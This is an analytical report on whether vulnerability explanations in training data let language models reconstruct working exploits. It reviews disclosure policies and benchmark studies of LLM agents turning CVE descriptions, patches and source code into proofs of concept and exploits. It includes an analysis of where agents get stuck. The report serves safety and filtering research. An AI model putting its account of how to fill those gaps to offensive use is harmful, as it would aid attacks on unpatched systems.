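# Whether descriptive attack explanations let a language model reconstruct working exploits

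## What an attack explanation contains and what a working exploit needs

Language models learn to recognize cyberattacks from text such as vulnerability notices, analyses of flawed code, and accounts of past break-ins. The same text may teach a model to attack. One possible safeguard is a pretraining filter, which removes chosen documents or passages from the text on which developers first train a model. A script that breaks into a system when run is an easy case for such a filter. Explanations are harder because defenders want a model trained on them, but they may contain enough detail that a capable model could turn them back into attack code.

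In this report, an attack explanation describes what flaw an attack uses and why it works, without the code or commands to carry it out. Operational content is the code, commands or step-by-step procedure that carries out the attack when run or followed. The gap between them depends on what security writers include in their explanations and what else an attack needs.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each catalogue entry is called a CVE and has an identifier and a short description. The maker of the product usually repairs the flaw with a patch, which is a change to the program, and announces it in an advisory,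 a public notice that typically gives the affected versions, the type of flaw and its severity. Many users install the patch late, and until they do, the flaw is an n-day on their systems (some papers write one-day), meaning that it is public and still open to attack. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about. Attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, which security researchers call patch diffing and Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens to spot the difference.

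A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that triggers a vulnerability, for example by crashing the product. A working exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have, such as higher privileges or the ability to run code. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws in the Firefox browser and used automated checks to distinguish the two. A PoC counted if it crashed the vulnerable version of the browser's JavaScript engine but not the patched one. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that code inside the engine's sandbox cannot reach, and again only on the vulnerable version. The best model produced PoCs for 14 of 18 flaws and exploits for 8. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection.

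### What each kind of security text usually contains

A CVE entry is the least detailed kind of attack explanation. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, whoever publishes one must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw (with a temporary exception if it is still undetermined), summarize the flaw in prose and link to a public reference. They should name the affected functions or commands only to the degree needed to identify the flaw. The rules don't require them to explain how to trigger it. An older style guide, the CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing*, offers a one-sentence template with a slot for the "vector", meaning the inputs or processes that an attacker needs. A writer who doesn't know the vector writes "via unspecified vectors".

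Vendor advisories differ in how much they disclose. Microsoft's give the class of bug, its severity, a short FAQ and a rating of how likely exploitation is. Oracle is stricter. Its *Disclosure Policies* rule out giving any specifics beyond the advisory and its accompanying notes, and distributing exploit or proof-of-concept code. Under its *Reporting Vulnerabilities* policy, Oracle credits outside researchers only if they also withhold the exact details. Open-source projects tend to disclose more. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examines 3,798 reviewed GitHub advisories and 4,033 bug bounty reports, and finds that they describe the nature of the flaw, its impact and how the project resolved it. Because the code is public, the description of the resolution can lead a reader straight to the lines that changed.

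In a root-cause analysis, an engineer explains which assumption in the code was wrong, where the program relies on it, and under what conditions it fails. Even without code, this explanation narrows an attacker's search more than an advisory would.

A detection rule is a pattern that monitoring software compares with network traffic, logs or files. It describes an attack by the traces it leaves. Some rules match general behaviour, and others include a fragment of the attacker's input, which is operational content.

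A full technical writeup combines all of this and often follows the flaw from discovery to demonstration. Many writeups include code, so they are not purely descriptive. The best count comes from *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 470,921 proof-of-concept (PoC) reports from 13 public sources. In 68.4% of them, code triggers the flaw. The rest typically give a web address, an input or manual steps, which are also operational content. Because the collection contains only PoC reports, the percentage doesn't show how much of all security writing contains code. Dang and colleagues could match a report to only 21.1% of the CVEs in their data, though the true share is probably higher because fewer than a fifth of the reports carried a CVE number. When a writeup mixes description with operational content, a filter that works on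 whole documents must keep both or remove both.

### A fictional advisory and its missing parts

Suppose that the maker of an invented web product publishes this:

> Quillbarrow Desk, a web application for handling support tickets, does not check permissions correctly in one of its administrative functions. This lets a logged-in user without administrator rights change other users' account details in versions 3.0 to 3.4. The severity is high, and customers should update to version 3.5.

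A reader learns the product, the versions, the type of flaw (a missing permission check) and the effect. The advisory also gives away the attacker's starting position, an ordinary account, and the existence of a fixed version to compare with the old one. In the CVE template the same facts would come out as a missing authorization flaw that lets remote authenticated users change other users' details, via unspecified vectors. To attack a real installation, somebody would still have to supply five things:

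- The reachable entry point. "One of its administrative functions" could be any of dozens, and the attacker has to find the one without the check and a way to reach it from an ordinary account. The CVE Program guide distinguishes the part of a product where the error occurs from the part that accepts the attacker's input, and lets writers leave out both.
- The triggering input. The product will reject a request that lacks the right form or the right values, whatever the state of its permission checks. Dang and colleagues found trigger steps in only 58.0% of PoC reports, a genre that exists to provide them.
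- A matching environment. The attacker needs a copy of the product in a vulnerable version and a similar configuration to practise on, and then a target that resembles it. Some flaws appear only with certain options switched on.
- The step from trigger to gain. Something unexpected happens in the program, and the attacker has to turn it into access, control or data.
- Reliability. The exploit has to work on a system the attacker did not set up, preferably at the first attempt, and the attacker needs a way to tell that it worked. Plausible code is not enough. After an October 2026 fix for flaws in the web programming language PHP, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work, most of them probably written with AI, according to Hindustan Times.

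How much each part matters depends on the type of flaw. With a missing permission check, the fourth part is barely needed, because a user who gets the forbidden function to run has already gained something, and the PoC is more or less the exploit. With a flaw in how a program handles memory, the attacker first gets a crash and may need several more steps to turn that crash into control, which is why the scores for Firefox differ so much between PoCs and exploits. A three-sentence advisory therefore reveals much more about some flaws than about others of equal severity.

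Who writes the explanation also matters. A root-cause analysis of the Quillbarrow flaw would name the function and the condition it fails to test. This would supply the first missing part and most of the second in prose, so a filter that looks for code would not remove it.

Human analysts can usually fill the gaps, but only with a lot of work. For *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018), experienced researchers spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux software from public reports. With a single report from a popular security forum, success rates ranged from 4.5% to 43.8%. Pooling every available reference and adding common-sense guesses raised the rate to 54.9%. More than 87% of the reports left out installation options and configuration, but the analysts could often guess those. They got stuck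 when a report lacked a proof-of-concept file (11.7%) or, more often, a method of triggering the flaw (26.4%). Debugging, which meant running the program, watching what it did, changing something and trying again, brought the success rate to 95.9%.

That last jump matters for filtering because most of what the reports lacked came from the running program and the analysts' experience, neither of which is in the text. The study's task was also easier than building an exploit from an explanation alone. Most of the reports came with a PoC file, which gave the analysts far more than an advisory would, and they only had to reproduce the flaw, which takes less than writing a working exploit.

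Dang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 flaws of 32 types. Their participants reproduced 42 directly from the reports and 118 in total. By then a language model could infer some missing details, such as a suitable operating system, and the participants credited that help for 37 of the flaws they had first failed to reproduce. Of the 32 they never reproduced, 22 failed because of the environment, for instance because the vulnerable version was no longer available, and even a detailed explanation can't supply that.

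### Three meanings of "reconstruct"

People who worry that a model could reconstruct an exploit may mean any of three things, and a filter affects each differently.

A model may reproduce a published exploit, or something close to it, from its training data. The explanation then plays no part, and the obvious remedy is to remove exploit code from the training data. This works only if the filter catches every version, which is difficult because nearly half of the CVEs for which Dang and colleagues found any PoC report had more than one such report.

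A model may instead build an exploit from a description in its context, meaning its prompt or something its tools fetch while it works. In an early experiment, reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent CVE descriptions of 15 flaws. The agent was a language model connected to tools such as a terminal, so it could act, see the result and try again. They note that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker must recreate the steps. Eleven of the flaws came after the knowledge cutoff of the model, GPT-4, which is the date its training data ends. The model therefore could not have recalled those eleven from training, but it could have recalled the other four. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found some of the missing parts there instead of working them out. Xiao and colleagues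 ruled out both recall and web search in their tests on Windows by choosing flaws newer than the cutoff of every model they tested and cutting off network access. They supplied Microsoft's advisory together with the program before and after the patch.

Filtering a public advisory out of the pretraining data does not keep it from an attacker, who can copy it from the vendor's website into the prompt. A model that has memorized the advisory for a known flaw therefore saves its user little more than a search.

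The third meaning concerns flaws the model has never seen, in training or in a prompt. A model that has read thousands of explanations might have learned how a certain kind of mistake comes about, where programmers tend to make it and what an attacker does next, and might apply that to new code. There are hints that explanations contain this kind of general knowledge. The analysts in the study by Mu and colleagues used reports of similar flaws to work out the badly documented ones. Dang and colleagues found PoCs for SQL injection, an attack on a website's database, so alike that they suggest making templates. But they also found two privilege management flaws with similar profiles that needed quite different PoCs, because each depended on particular system calls. The amount that carries over may therefore differ between classes of flaw. These observations also come from human analysts and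 published reports, so they don't show what a model learns from its training.

Whether to filter explanations out of training data depends on this third meaning, because removing code deals with recall and no training filter can change what a user puts in the prompt. The case for filtering therefore has to be based on what explanations teach a model to do with flaws they don't describe. Most experiments test the second meaning. They give a finished model a description and count the exploits it produces, which mixes what the description supplied with the skill the model already had. Some of that skill may come from explanations in its training data, and some from ordinary programming text. To separate these two sources of skill, an experimenter would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training text included the explanations, then test both on flaws that neither had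 read about.

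## Three answers to the question

Whether a model can rebuild attacks from explanations depends on how much of the attack an explanation contains and where the model gets the rest. Statements by security researchers, software vendors and AI developers point to three answers. The first is that the explanation is enough, because a capable model can do the remaining work. The second is that the explanation leaves out the parts that attackers find hardest. The third is that the ability comes mostly from other sources, so keeping or removing explanations changes little.

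Almost all of these people were discussing patches, disclosure rules or a particular model rather than training filters, and none of them has made any of the three arguments in full. Several have said things that favour more than one answer, and researchers at Anthropic have said things that favour all three.

### The explanation is enough

1. *An explanation removes the search.* Before attacking a program, somebody has to find a flaw in it, and the explanation gives the flaw away. Researchers whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reported that agents could exploit real vulnerabilities when they had a description, but "still perform poorly" on flaws unknown to them.
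2. *The remaining steps follow from general skill.* Xiao and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug", and add that a working exploit is then "often simply a matter of time".
3. *Capable models have that skill.* Attackers used to depend on scarce experts in reverse engineering, which means working out from a finished program how it functions. With the newest models, according to Xiao and colleagues, this bottleneck "has largely fallen away".
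4. *A model can recover what the text leaves out.* Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, point out that when developers censor dangerous knowledge, hints of it can remain "scattered across various training documents", and a model might piece them together.

If all four premises hold, a developer who removes exploit scripts from the training data but keeps the explanations makes it only slightly harder for the model to produce working exploits.

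Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, wrote a working exploit within half an hour with a language model's help, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He started from the code changes in several security patches for React, a widely used web framework. Experienced reverse engineers used to need days to do this. Anand concludes that the usual practice of giving vendors up to 90 days before disclosing a vulnerability no longer makes sense, partly because it assumes that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. But he has more than ten years of experience, so the half hour is how long an expert took with a model's help.

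Google's Project Zero (2019), which looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software, took a similar view of patches before language models could help attackers study them. The team writes that attackers study patches and "quickly establish the full details" even when the vendor and the finder try to withhold them. It says that releasing a source-code patch publicly is usually equivalent to public disclosure.

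A patch, however, differs from an explanation because it contains the changed code and so marks the exact lines that were wrong. In their Firefox tests, Xiao and colleagues gave the models the patch without the advisory text, so those results show what a model can do with code. A root-cause analysis that names the function and the missing check reveals nearly as much as a patch, but an advisory or a CVE entry does not. Researchers' claims about patches therefore apply much better to detailed explanations than to short ones.

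The argument from scattered hints is more general. Treutlein and colleagues study what they call inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden fact by combining indirect evidence from many training documents, none of which states the fact. After training, the researchers ask questions that the model can answer well only if it has inferred the fact, and they put none of the training documents in the prompt. In one test, the documents gave only the distances from an unnamed city to known ones, and the model worked out that the city was Paris.

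For cyberattacks, *z* might be a trigger or a technique that a filter has removed, and the evidence would be the advisories, root-cause analyses and detection rules that mention its cause or its traces. This is easier than the Paris test in one respect, because a root-cause analysis states the flaw outright. But Paris was already well covered in the model's training data, so the model only had to connect the evidence to it, whereas the trigger for a particular flaw is often absent from that data and the model would have to construct it. None of the five tasks concerns security, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex structures. They leave open how relevant it was in practice for the models of 2024.

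### The explanation leaves out the hard part

People who publish details of flaws have had to decide for decades how much those details help attackers. Their reasons for thinking that a description alone helps rather little go roughly like this:

1. *A description covers only part of an attack.* Project Zero usually discloses one flaw out of the several that an attacker has to combine. The attacker still faces "substantial additional research and development" to complete the exploit and make it reliable.
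2. *Even a proof of concept falls short of an attack.* It shows only that a bug is "reproducible or reachable", write Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, and not that an attacker could do harm with it. An explanation without a proof of concept provides less still.
3. *Real attacks have to be reliable.* An attacker may get only one attempt. Cheng and colleagues note that stability is therefore often critical in exploits that people buy and sell.
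4. *Attackers who can fill the gaps hardly need the explanation.* In Project Zero's view, anybody able to turn a bug report into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar one without it, by finding another flaw or using one of the many already public. Less able attackers wait for someone to leak a finished exploit, or for a flaw that needs little extra work.

It follows that a developer can keep explanations in the training data at little risk, provided that the operational content is gone.

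Disclosure policies suggest what vendors and researchers think attackers lack. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately so that the vendor can offer a fix before anyone publishes "detailed vulnerability or exploit information", in the words of Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Microsoft objects most strongly when code is published early. After outsiders disclosed six flaws without telling the company first, its *A shared responsibility* (2026) called it "never justifiable" to give attackers proof-of-concept code for unpatched flaws.

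Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and users then have 30 days to install it before the team publishes details of the flaw. If the patch comes out on day 47, the details follow on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team normally publishes on day 90, although it may allow a short extension when a fix is close. If Project Zero sees attackers already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to release a patch instead of 90.

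When Willis (2021) announced the 30-day delay for Project Zero, he explained that vendors feared the release of technical details before most users had installed the patch. He acknowledged that without the details, defenders find it harder to assess their own risk, decide which patches to install first, test whether a patch works, look for related flaws and write detection signatures. He still believed that publishing did more good than harm, and presented the delay as a concession that might end a long dispute. Under a trial that began in 2025, the team also announces within a week that it has reported a flaw, but gives no technical details. CyberScoop quotes Willis calling this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

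AI developers have begun to copy the practice. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally requires a 30-day wait between releasing a patch and publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the fix "before detailed exploitation information is public". The rule covers flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic may shorten the wait if the details are already public or if defenders need them to stop attacks in progress.

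Microsoft has replaced code with description for some of the security firms in its Active Protections Program, which gives them early information about flaws so that they can prepare defences. In 2025 attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, and Microsoft looked into whether a partner in the program had leaked the details. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the company then stopped sending proof-of-concept code to some partners and offered them "a more general written description" instead. Under the program's rules, partners in countries with mandatory disclosure laws now get general information, without proof-of-concept code, six hours before Microsoft's monthly update. Other partners can get fuller guidance one to five days ahead.

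So Microsoft considers a general description safer than code. But a more general description explains less, and the six-hour limit suggests that Microsoft sees some risk even in that. Project Zero holds back its whole initial report, which describes the flaw in technical detail. A training filter would have to draw the line between a full explanation and the code that carries out the attack, and neither organization draws it there.

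The timing is different too. A 30-day delay works because users install the patch in the meantime, but a developer who collects training text a year later will find all the details public. The policies are good evidence of what experienced people think attackers lack, but not of whether a filter would keep it from a model.

Some practitioners have also been sceptical about language models in particular. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the conclusions that Fang and colleagues drew from their early agent. He described their data set as small and mostly made up of familiar web software flaws. Many such flaws take little work to exploit once triggered, so an agent's success with them would not show that it could exploit a memory flaw in a browser. Project Zero makes a similar exception in its own argument for flaws that need little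 extra work and that opportunistic attackers wait for. These include design flaws and logic bugs, such as the missing permission check in Quillbarrow Desk.

A bigger difficulty is that Project Zero's argument assumes the missing work will be done by people, who need weeks for it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that defences which rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become much weaker, because models get through tedious steps quickly. The warning is about protections built into software, but a missing trigger or an unstated configuration is friction too. An agent with a copy of the vulnerable program can test one guess after another, much as the analysts in the study by Mu and colleagues did when they turned to debugging. The text may well omit the hard part, but the agent may be able to work it out from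 the program.

### The ability comes from elsewhere

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Most of this argument comes from Carlini and colleagues' account of the model.

1. *Skill at exploitation came along with general skill.* Anthropic did not "explicitly train" the model for it, they write. It was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".
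2. *The model can attack flaws that nobody has explained.* It found and exploited zero-days, for which no advisory or writeup existed.
3. *It can use methods that nobody has published.* Seunghyun Lee, who helped build a test of exploit writing called ExploitBench, studied one of the model's attacks on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Cheng and colleagues quote his verdict that it succeeded "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".
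4. *Users can supply whatever else the task needs.* Besides the advisory, this includes a debugger and a copy of the program, and no training filter affects any of it.

On these premises, removing explanations makes the model less useful to defenders and hardly less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements helped the model both exploit and repair flaws. If so, a developer could not train away the model's skill at attacking without losing some of its skill at repair.

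The zero-day tests show how much a model can do when it has no explanation of a flaw and must learn about it from the program. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, and ran the program to check, adding debugging code where useful. It then either reported finding nothing or produced a bug report with a proof of concept. The researchers preferred zero-days partly because they could not easily tell whether a model had found a known flaw through skill or memory.

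Anand's experience outside the laboratory is consistent with this. When he reported a serious flaw in an online store in April, the vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. A staff member who sorted such reports said that once somebody had found a flaw with an AI tool, waves of nearly identical reports followed. Like Anand, the other ten people presumably had no advisory to work from.

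Anthropic's researchers say that nobody explicitly trained the model to write exploits, which leaves open how much it had learned from reading about them. General-purpose models normally train on a large amount of public text, including a lot of security writing. Testing on zero-days rules out that the model remembered those flaws, but explanations of other flaws may still have helped.

The exploits contain hints that reading played a part. Carlini and colleagues call one of their zero-day exploits "rather standard" because it applies a well-known technique to a new flaw. A model most likely learns a technique like that from text, though the text could be exploit code or a textbook as easily as an incident writeup. Lee's example is stronger evidence for invention, but he says he had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as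 too complex. Since a person who knew the field could think of the plan, the model's contribution may have been to carry it out.

Carlini and colleagues grant that the model could conceivably have drawn on prior knowledge to exploit older flaws. They doubt it, because those exploits were about as sophisticated as the ones it wrote for zero-days. The comparison is sensible, but it bears on whether the model remembered particular bugs, not on whether it used general lessons from security writing. Outsiders can also check only a small part of the account so far. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when the researchers wrote it, so they withheld the details, and they acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify.

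### Where the answers part

The three answers lead to different predictions on four questions.

| Question | If the explanation is enough | If it leaves out the hard part | If the ability comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a description add in context? | A lot: models often succeed with it and rarely without it | Little, unless the model also gets a trigger or a working test environment | Perhaps a lot, and just as much for a model that never trained on explanations |
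| Does a stronger model need less text? | Yes, until a short advisory will do | Only for flaws where little is missing | Yes, until it needs only the program |
| Do explanations learned in training transfer to new flaws? | Yes, enough to help it write exploits | They help it recognize flaws, but hardly help it exploit them | Hardly: general skill does the work |
| Can a filter separate explanation from operational content? | It can separate the texts, but the model rebuilds what is missing | Mostly, and this keeps the valuable part from the model | Perhaps, but the model's attacking skill changes little either way |

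A high success rate with descriptions would be weak evidence that the model needs them, because a model with enough general skill might build the same exploits without them, only more slowly. Measuring what the descriptions add requires running the same model on the same flaws without them.

The meaning of a result also depends on what the model had besides the advisory. Suppose a stronger model succeeds with a shorter advisory. If it had only the text, the advisory must have left out little that the model couldn't infer. But a model that also had a running copy of the program may have found the missing trigger by trial and error, in which case the experiment shows the value of the copy.

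People who think the explanation is enough and people who think the ability comes from elsewhere should agree that filtering out only exploit code achieves little. They disagree about whether to remove explanations as well. If explanations teach a model to exploit new flaws, removing them too would make it less dangerous but would also hurt defenders. If the ability comes from general skill, removing them would hurt defenders without making the model less dangerous. Many defenders would like to remove the code and keep the prose, but that compromise makes sense only if the hard part really is missing from explanations.

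That compromise also requires a filter that can separate descriptive from operational content, so it depends on how operational content is defined. A filter that looks for code would keep a root-cause analysis that names the faulty function and the missing check. Someone who believes the trigger is the main thing attackers lack would want that analysis removed, or at least the sentence that reveals the trigger.

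## How often models turn written descriptions into exploits

In April 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws with their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. Researchers have since run tests with more flaws and stricter checks. In one of them, the description made almost no difference, so the evidence that an explanation is enough is weaker than those two figures suggest.

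### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

Most of the 15 flaws were in web software, and the others were in Python packages and container software. The agent had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search, and the program connecting them was only 91 lines long. Fang and colleagues tested ten models in this agent and judged by hand whether each attack had worked. GPT-4 succeeded on 13 flaws. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two vulnerability scanners succeeded on none, though the scanners could not have carried out an attack.

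The 87% figure is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five runs. The success rate for a single run was 40%. Runs cost $3.52 on average, so an attacker who can try repeatedly loses little by failing a few times. The 40% rate is more relevant to an attacker who gets only one attempt at a target.

GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff and all four of the older ones. That gap is too small to show that remembering the older flaws helped. GPT-4 failed on one flaw because the web application was too hard for the agent to navigate, and on the other because the detailed description was in Chinese while the prompt was in English.

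Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one (7%). Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but if the description had only saved GPT-4 the search, the model should have exploited most of the five flaws it identified by itself. The description probably also supplied details useful for the exploit, such as the affected page or the conditions for the attack. The agent's design may also explain part of the difference, because without a description the agent usually picked one type of attack and kept trying variants of it.

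The description may also have given the agent the search terms it needed to find a public exploit, if one existed. Fang and colleagues don't say how many of the 15 flaws had public exploits, and they didn't repeat the experiment with web search switched off. This problem is more serious than Rohlf's objection that the set of flaws was small and familiar, because the agent may not have worked from the description at all. It couldn't have remembered exploits for the nine flaws it exploited from after the cutoff, but it could still have found them online. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish their prompts.

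### Larger tests

Researchers have since built more controlled tests. The largest, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,507 memory flaws from 188 open-source projects. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has agents attack 40 web applications with critical flaws. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 40 flaws but replaces the written description with the type of flaw and its location in the code.

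Two other groups wanted to automate reproducing known flaws, including installing the vulnerable software. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE, a system in which several language models divide the work and critique each other's results. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, screened 20 existing agents on three web flaws, then tested the best three agents on 80 flaws.

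| Test | What the agent received | What counted as success | Flaws | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues | Description, source code, running program | An input that crashes the vulnerable version and not the patched one | 1,507 | 22.0% |
| CVE-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues | Description, running application | One of eight harmful outcomes, such as changing the database | 40 | 13% in five tries |
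| AXE, by Sajadi and colleagues | Type and location of the flaw, source code, running application | The automatic checks from CVE-Bench | 40 | 30% in five tries |
| CVE-GENIE, by Ullah and colleagues | CVE entry, source code, and any patch, advisory or published PoC | A PoC and a program that confirms it, both approved by other models | 841 | 51% in up to three runs |
| Web reproduction, by Liu and colleagues | Description, source code | An installed application and a PoC that triggers the flaw, checked by hand | 80 | 22.5% in three tries |

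The percentages can't be read as a ranking because the agents had to do different things. CyberGym requires only a crash, while CVE-Bench requires actual harm to the application or its users. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their assessment methods often can't be compared.

The word "description" also covers different kinds of text. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the messages that programmers wrote for their patches. They kept only flaws whose messages gave the approximate location and the root cause. A CyberGym description is therefore closer to a short root-cause analysis than to a CVE entry.

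CVE-Bench takes its descriptions from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and they can contain very little detail. One entry, about a WordPress plugin for online courses, closely resembles the Quillbarrow advisory. It says that "multiple functions" lack a permission check and that outsiders can therefore add, change or delete data. Zhu and colleagues used the published patch to find the entry point for their reference exploit. They spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw in the benchmark, even with patches and, for some flaws, a published PoC.

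All five tests gave the model more than a written description. Every agent had the program's source code or a running copy, and most had both or could build a running copy themselves.

### The same model with more or less text

Zhu and colleagues ran their agents with and without the description of each flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper that tabulates CVE-Bench results over time, gives the original best success rates as 12.5% with the description and 10.0% without it, or five and four of the 40 flaws. In Fang and colleagues' earlier test, adding the description raised the number of flaws exploited from one to 13.

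Several things could explain the contrast. The flaws in CVE-Bench are all critical and may be harder to exploit, and some database entries may give too little detail to help much. The agents may also have been too weak to benefit. An agent that can't complete an attack on a flaw it understands will fail with or without a description, so a small difference between two low scores doesn't show that descriptions are useless to a better agent. The contrast does show that the fall from 87% to 7% is specific to one agent and one small set of flaws, and isn't a general measure of what descriptions add.

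Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced reliably with complete information and removed parts of that information, allowing three runs each time. Without the patch, the system reproduced 10 of the flaws. When they removed the advisory and any PoC but left the patch, it reproduced 11. With only the CVE description and the source code, it reproduced 9.

This is the best evidence in these tests that a short description can give a model much of what it needs to build a working exploit. However, the researchers deliberately chose easy flaws, so 9 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often descriptions suffice in general. The system also always had the source code, which it could search for whatever the description left out. In one case, it worked without the patch, from the source code and a description that named the vulnerable function and the kind of input that made it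 fail. It guessed from the code how the failure happened and triggered it on the second run. This took 20 minutes and cost $4.50. When the system also had the patch, it took 9 minutes and cost $0.67.

The patch made such a difference in that case partly because the developer had included a regression test, a small program that checks that an old bug has not returned, and the test closely resembled the published PoC. Patches can contain operational content that nobody labelled as an exploit, which is another reason to be careful about treating results from patches as results from explanations.

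About half of the 841 advisories in the larger CVE-GENIE run contained a PoC, which allows a rough comparison even closer to the question about filters. Combined across the 25 most common types of weakness, the success rate was 56% with a PoC and 43% without one. The gap varied widely by type. For flaws that expose confidential information, the system reproduced 15 of 20 with a PoC and only 5 of 23 without. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another user's browser, the rate was 46% either way, apparently because models know standard attacks of that kind well enough that an example adds nothing.

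Across all 841 flaws, however, CVE-GENIE seems to have done slightly better without a PoC. Ullah and colleagues report that 49% of all the flaws lacked one, compared with 54% of the flaws it reproduced. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, and the researchers did not choose at random which flaws had a PoC. The safest conclusion is that CVE-GENIE often succeeded without published attack code, in 231 cases by the researchers' count, as long as it had the source code.

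In AXE, Sajadi and colleagues told GPT-4o the type of each flaw and the file and lines where it was, but gave it no prose description. The model also had the source code and a running application, but no internet access. It exploited 12 of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, compared with 4 when it had only the running application. The second test removed both the location and the source code, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

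In one of the 12 successes, the public database entry contained little more than the fact that a WordPress plugin managed privileges improperly. Sajadi and colleagues first had to tell the agent where to look in the code, a location they had worked out by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits. The agent worked out the rest from the code and the running application, including a value it had to fetch from the site before the attack would work.

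### Where the agents got stuck

The failures are more informative than the scores, because they show which of the missing parts of an attack the models could not supply.

Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 failed attempts, some of which had more than one cause. In 15, the agent misunderstood what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In 11, it targeted the wrong part of the application, nearly always by picking the wrong entry point. It ignored a precondition, such as a login or a particular setting, in 11 attempts. Only 6 failed because of the details of the attack itself. In 4, the label for the type of flaw misled the agent. For instance, it considered only reading files when the flaw also let an attacker create or delete them.

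In the web reproduction study, installing the software was a large part of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that agents reproduced 63% of the flaws in a class that affects JavaScript libraries, which are usually simple to install. SQL injection is among the best-documented attacks, but the agents reproduced none of the SQL injection flaws, which require a working database and often a login.

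Liu and colleagues then tested how much the login mattered, using 12 SQL injection flaws. The best combination of agent and model triggered 67% of the flaws when given a valid login token, 50% when the agent was told to log in by itself, and 8% without any information about logging in. The sample is small, but all nine combinations of agent and model showed the same decline. The agent lacked login information specific to one installation, which an advisory or root-cause analysis would not normally contain.

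Ullah and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CVE-GENIE, which was limited to 45 minutes and $5 per flaw and ran out of time or money in 198 of its failures. About 80% of these came from running out of money, and the agents had got stuck either while installing the software (41%) or while writing the exploit (59%). In CyberGym, where Wang and colleagues supplied a working copy of the software, agents mostly solved the tasks that needed few steps and a short input.

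These results fit the view that explanations leave out the hard part, at least for the models of 2024 and 2025. Somewhat unexpectedly, the agents working on web flaws failed mostly on the environment, the entry point and the preconditions, and much less often on the attack input. An attacker with some experience could supply several of the missing pieces by hand in a few minutes, as Liu and colleagues did with the login token. The end-to-end scores may therefore understate what a person and a model can do together.

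### The same text with different models

Fang and colleagues gave different models the same descriptions and tools, and the number of flaws the models exploited ranged from 0 to 13. The weaker models seemed much worse at using tools, and a model that couldn't operate a browser or a terminal couldn't make use of the descriptions, whatever they contained.

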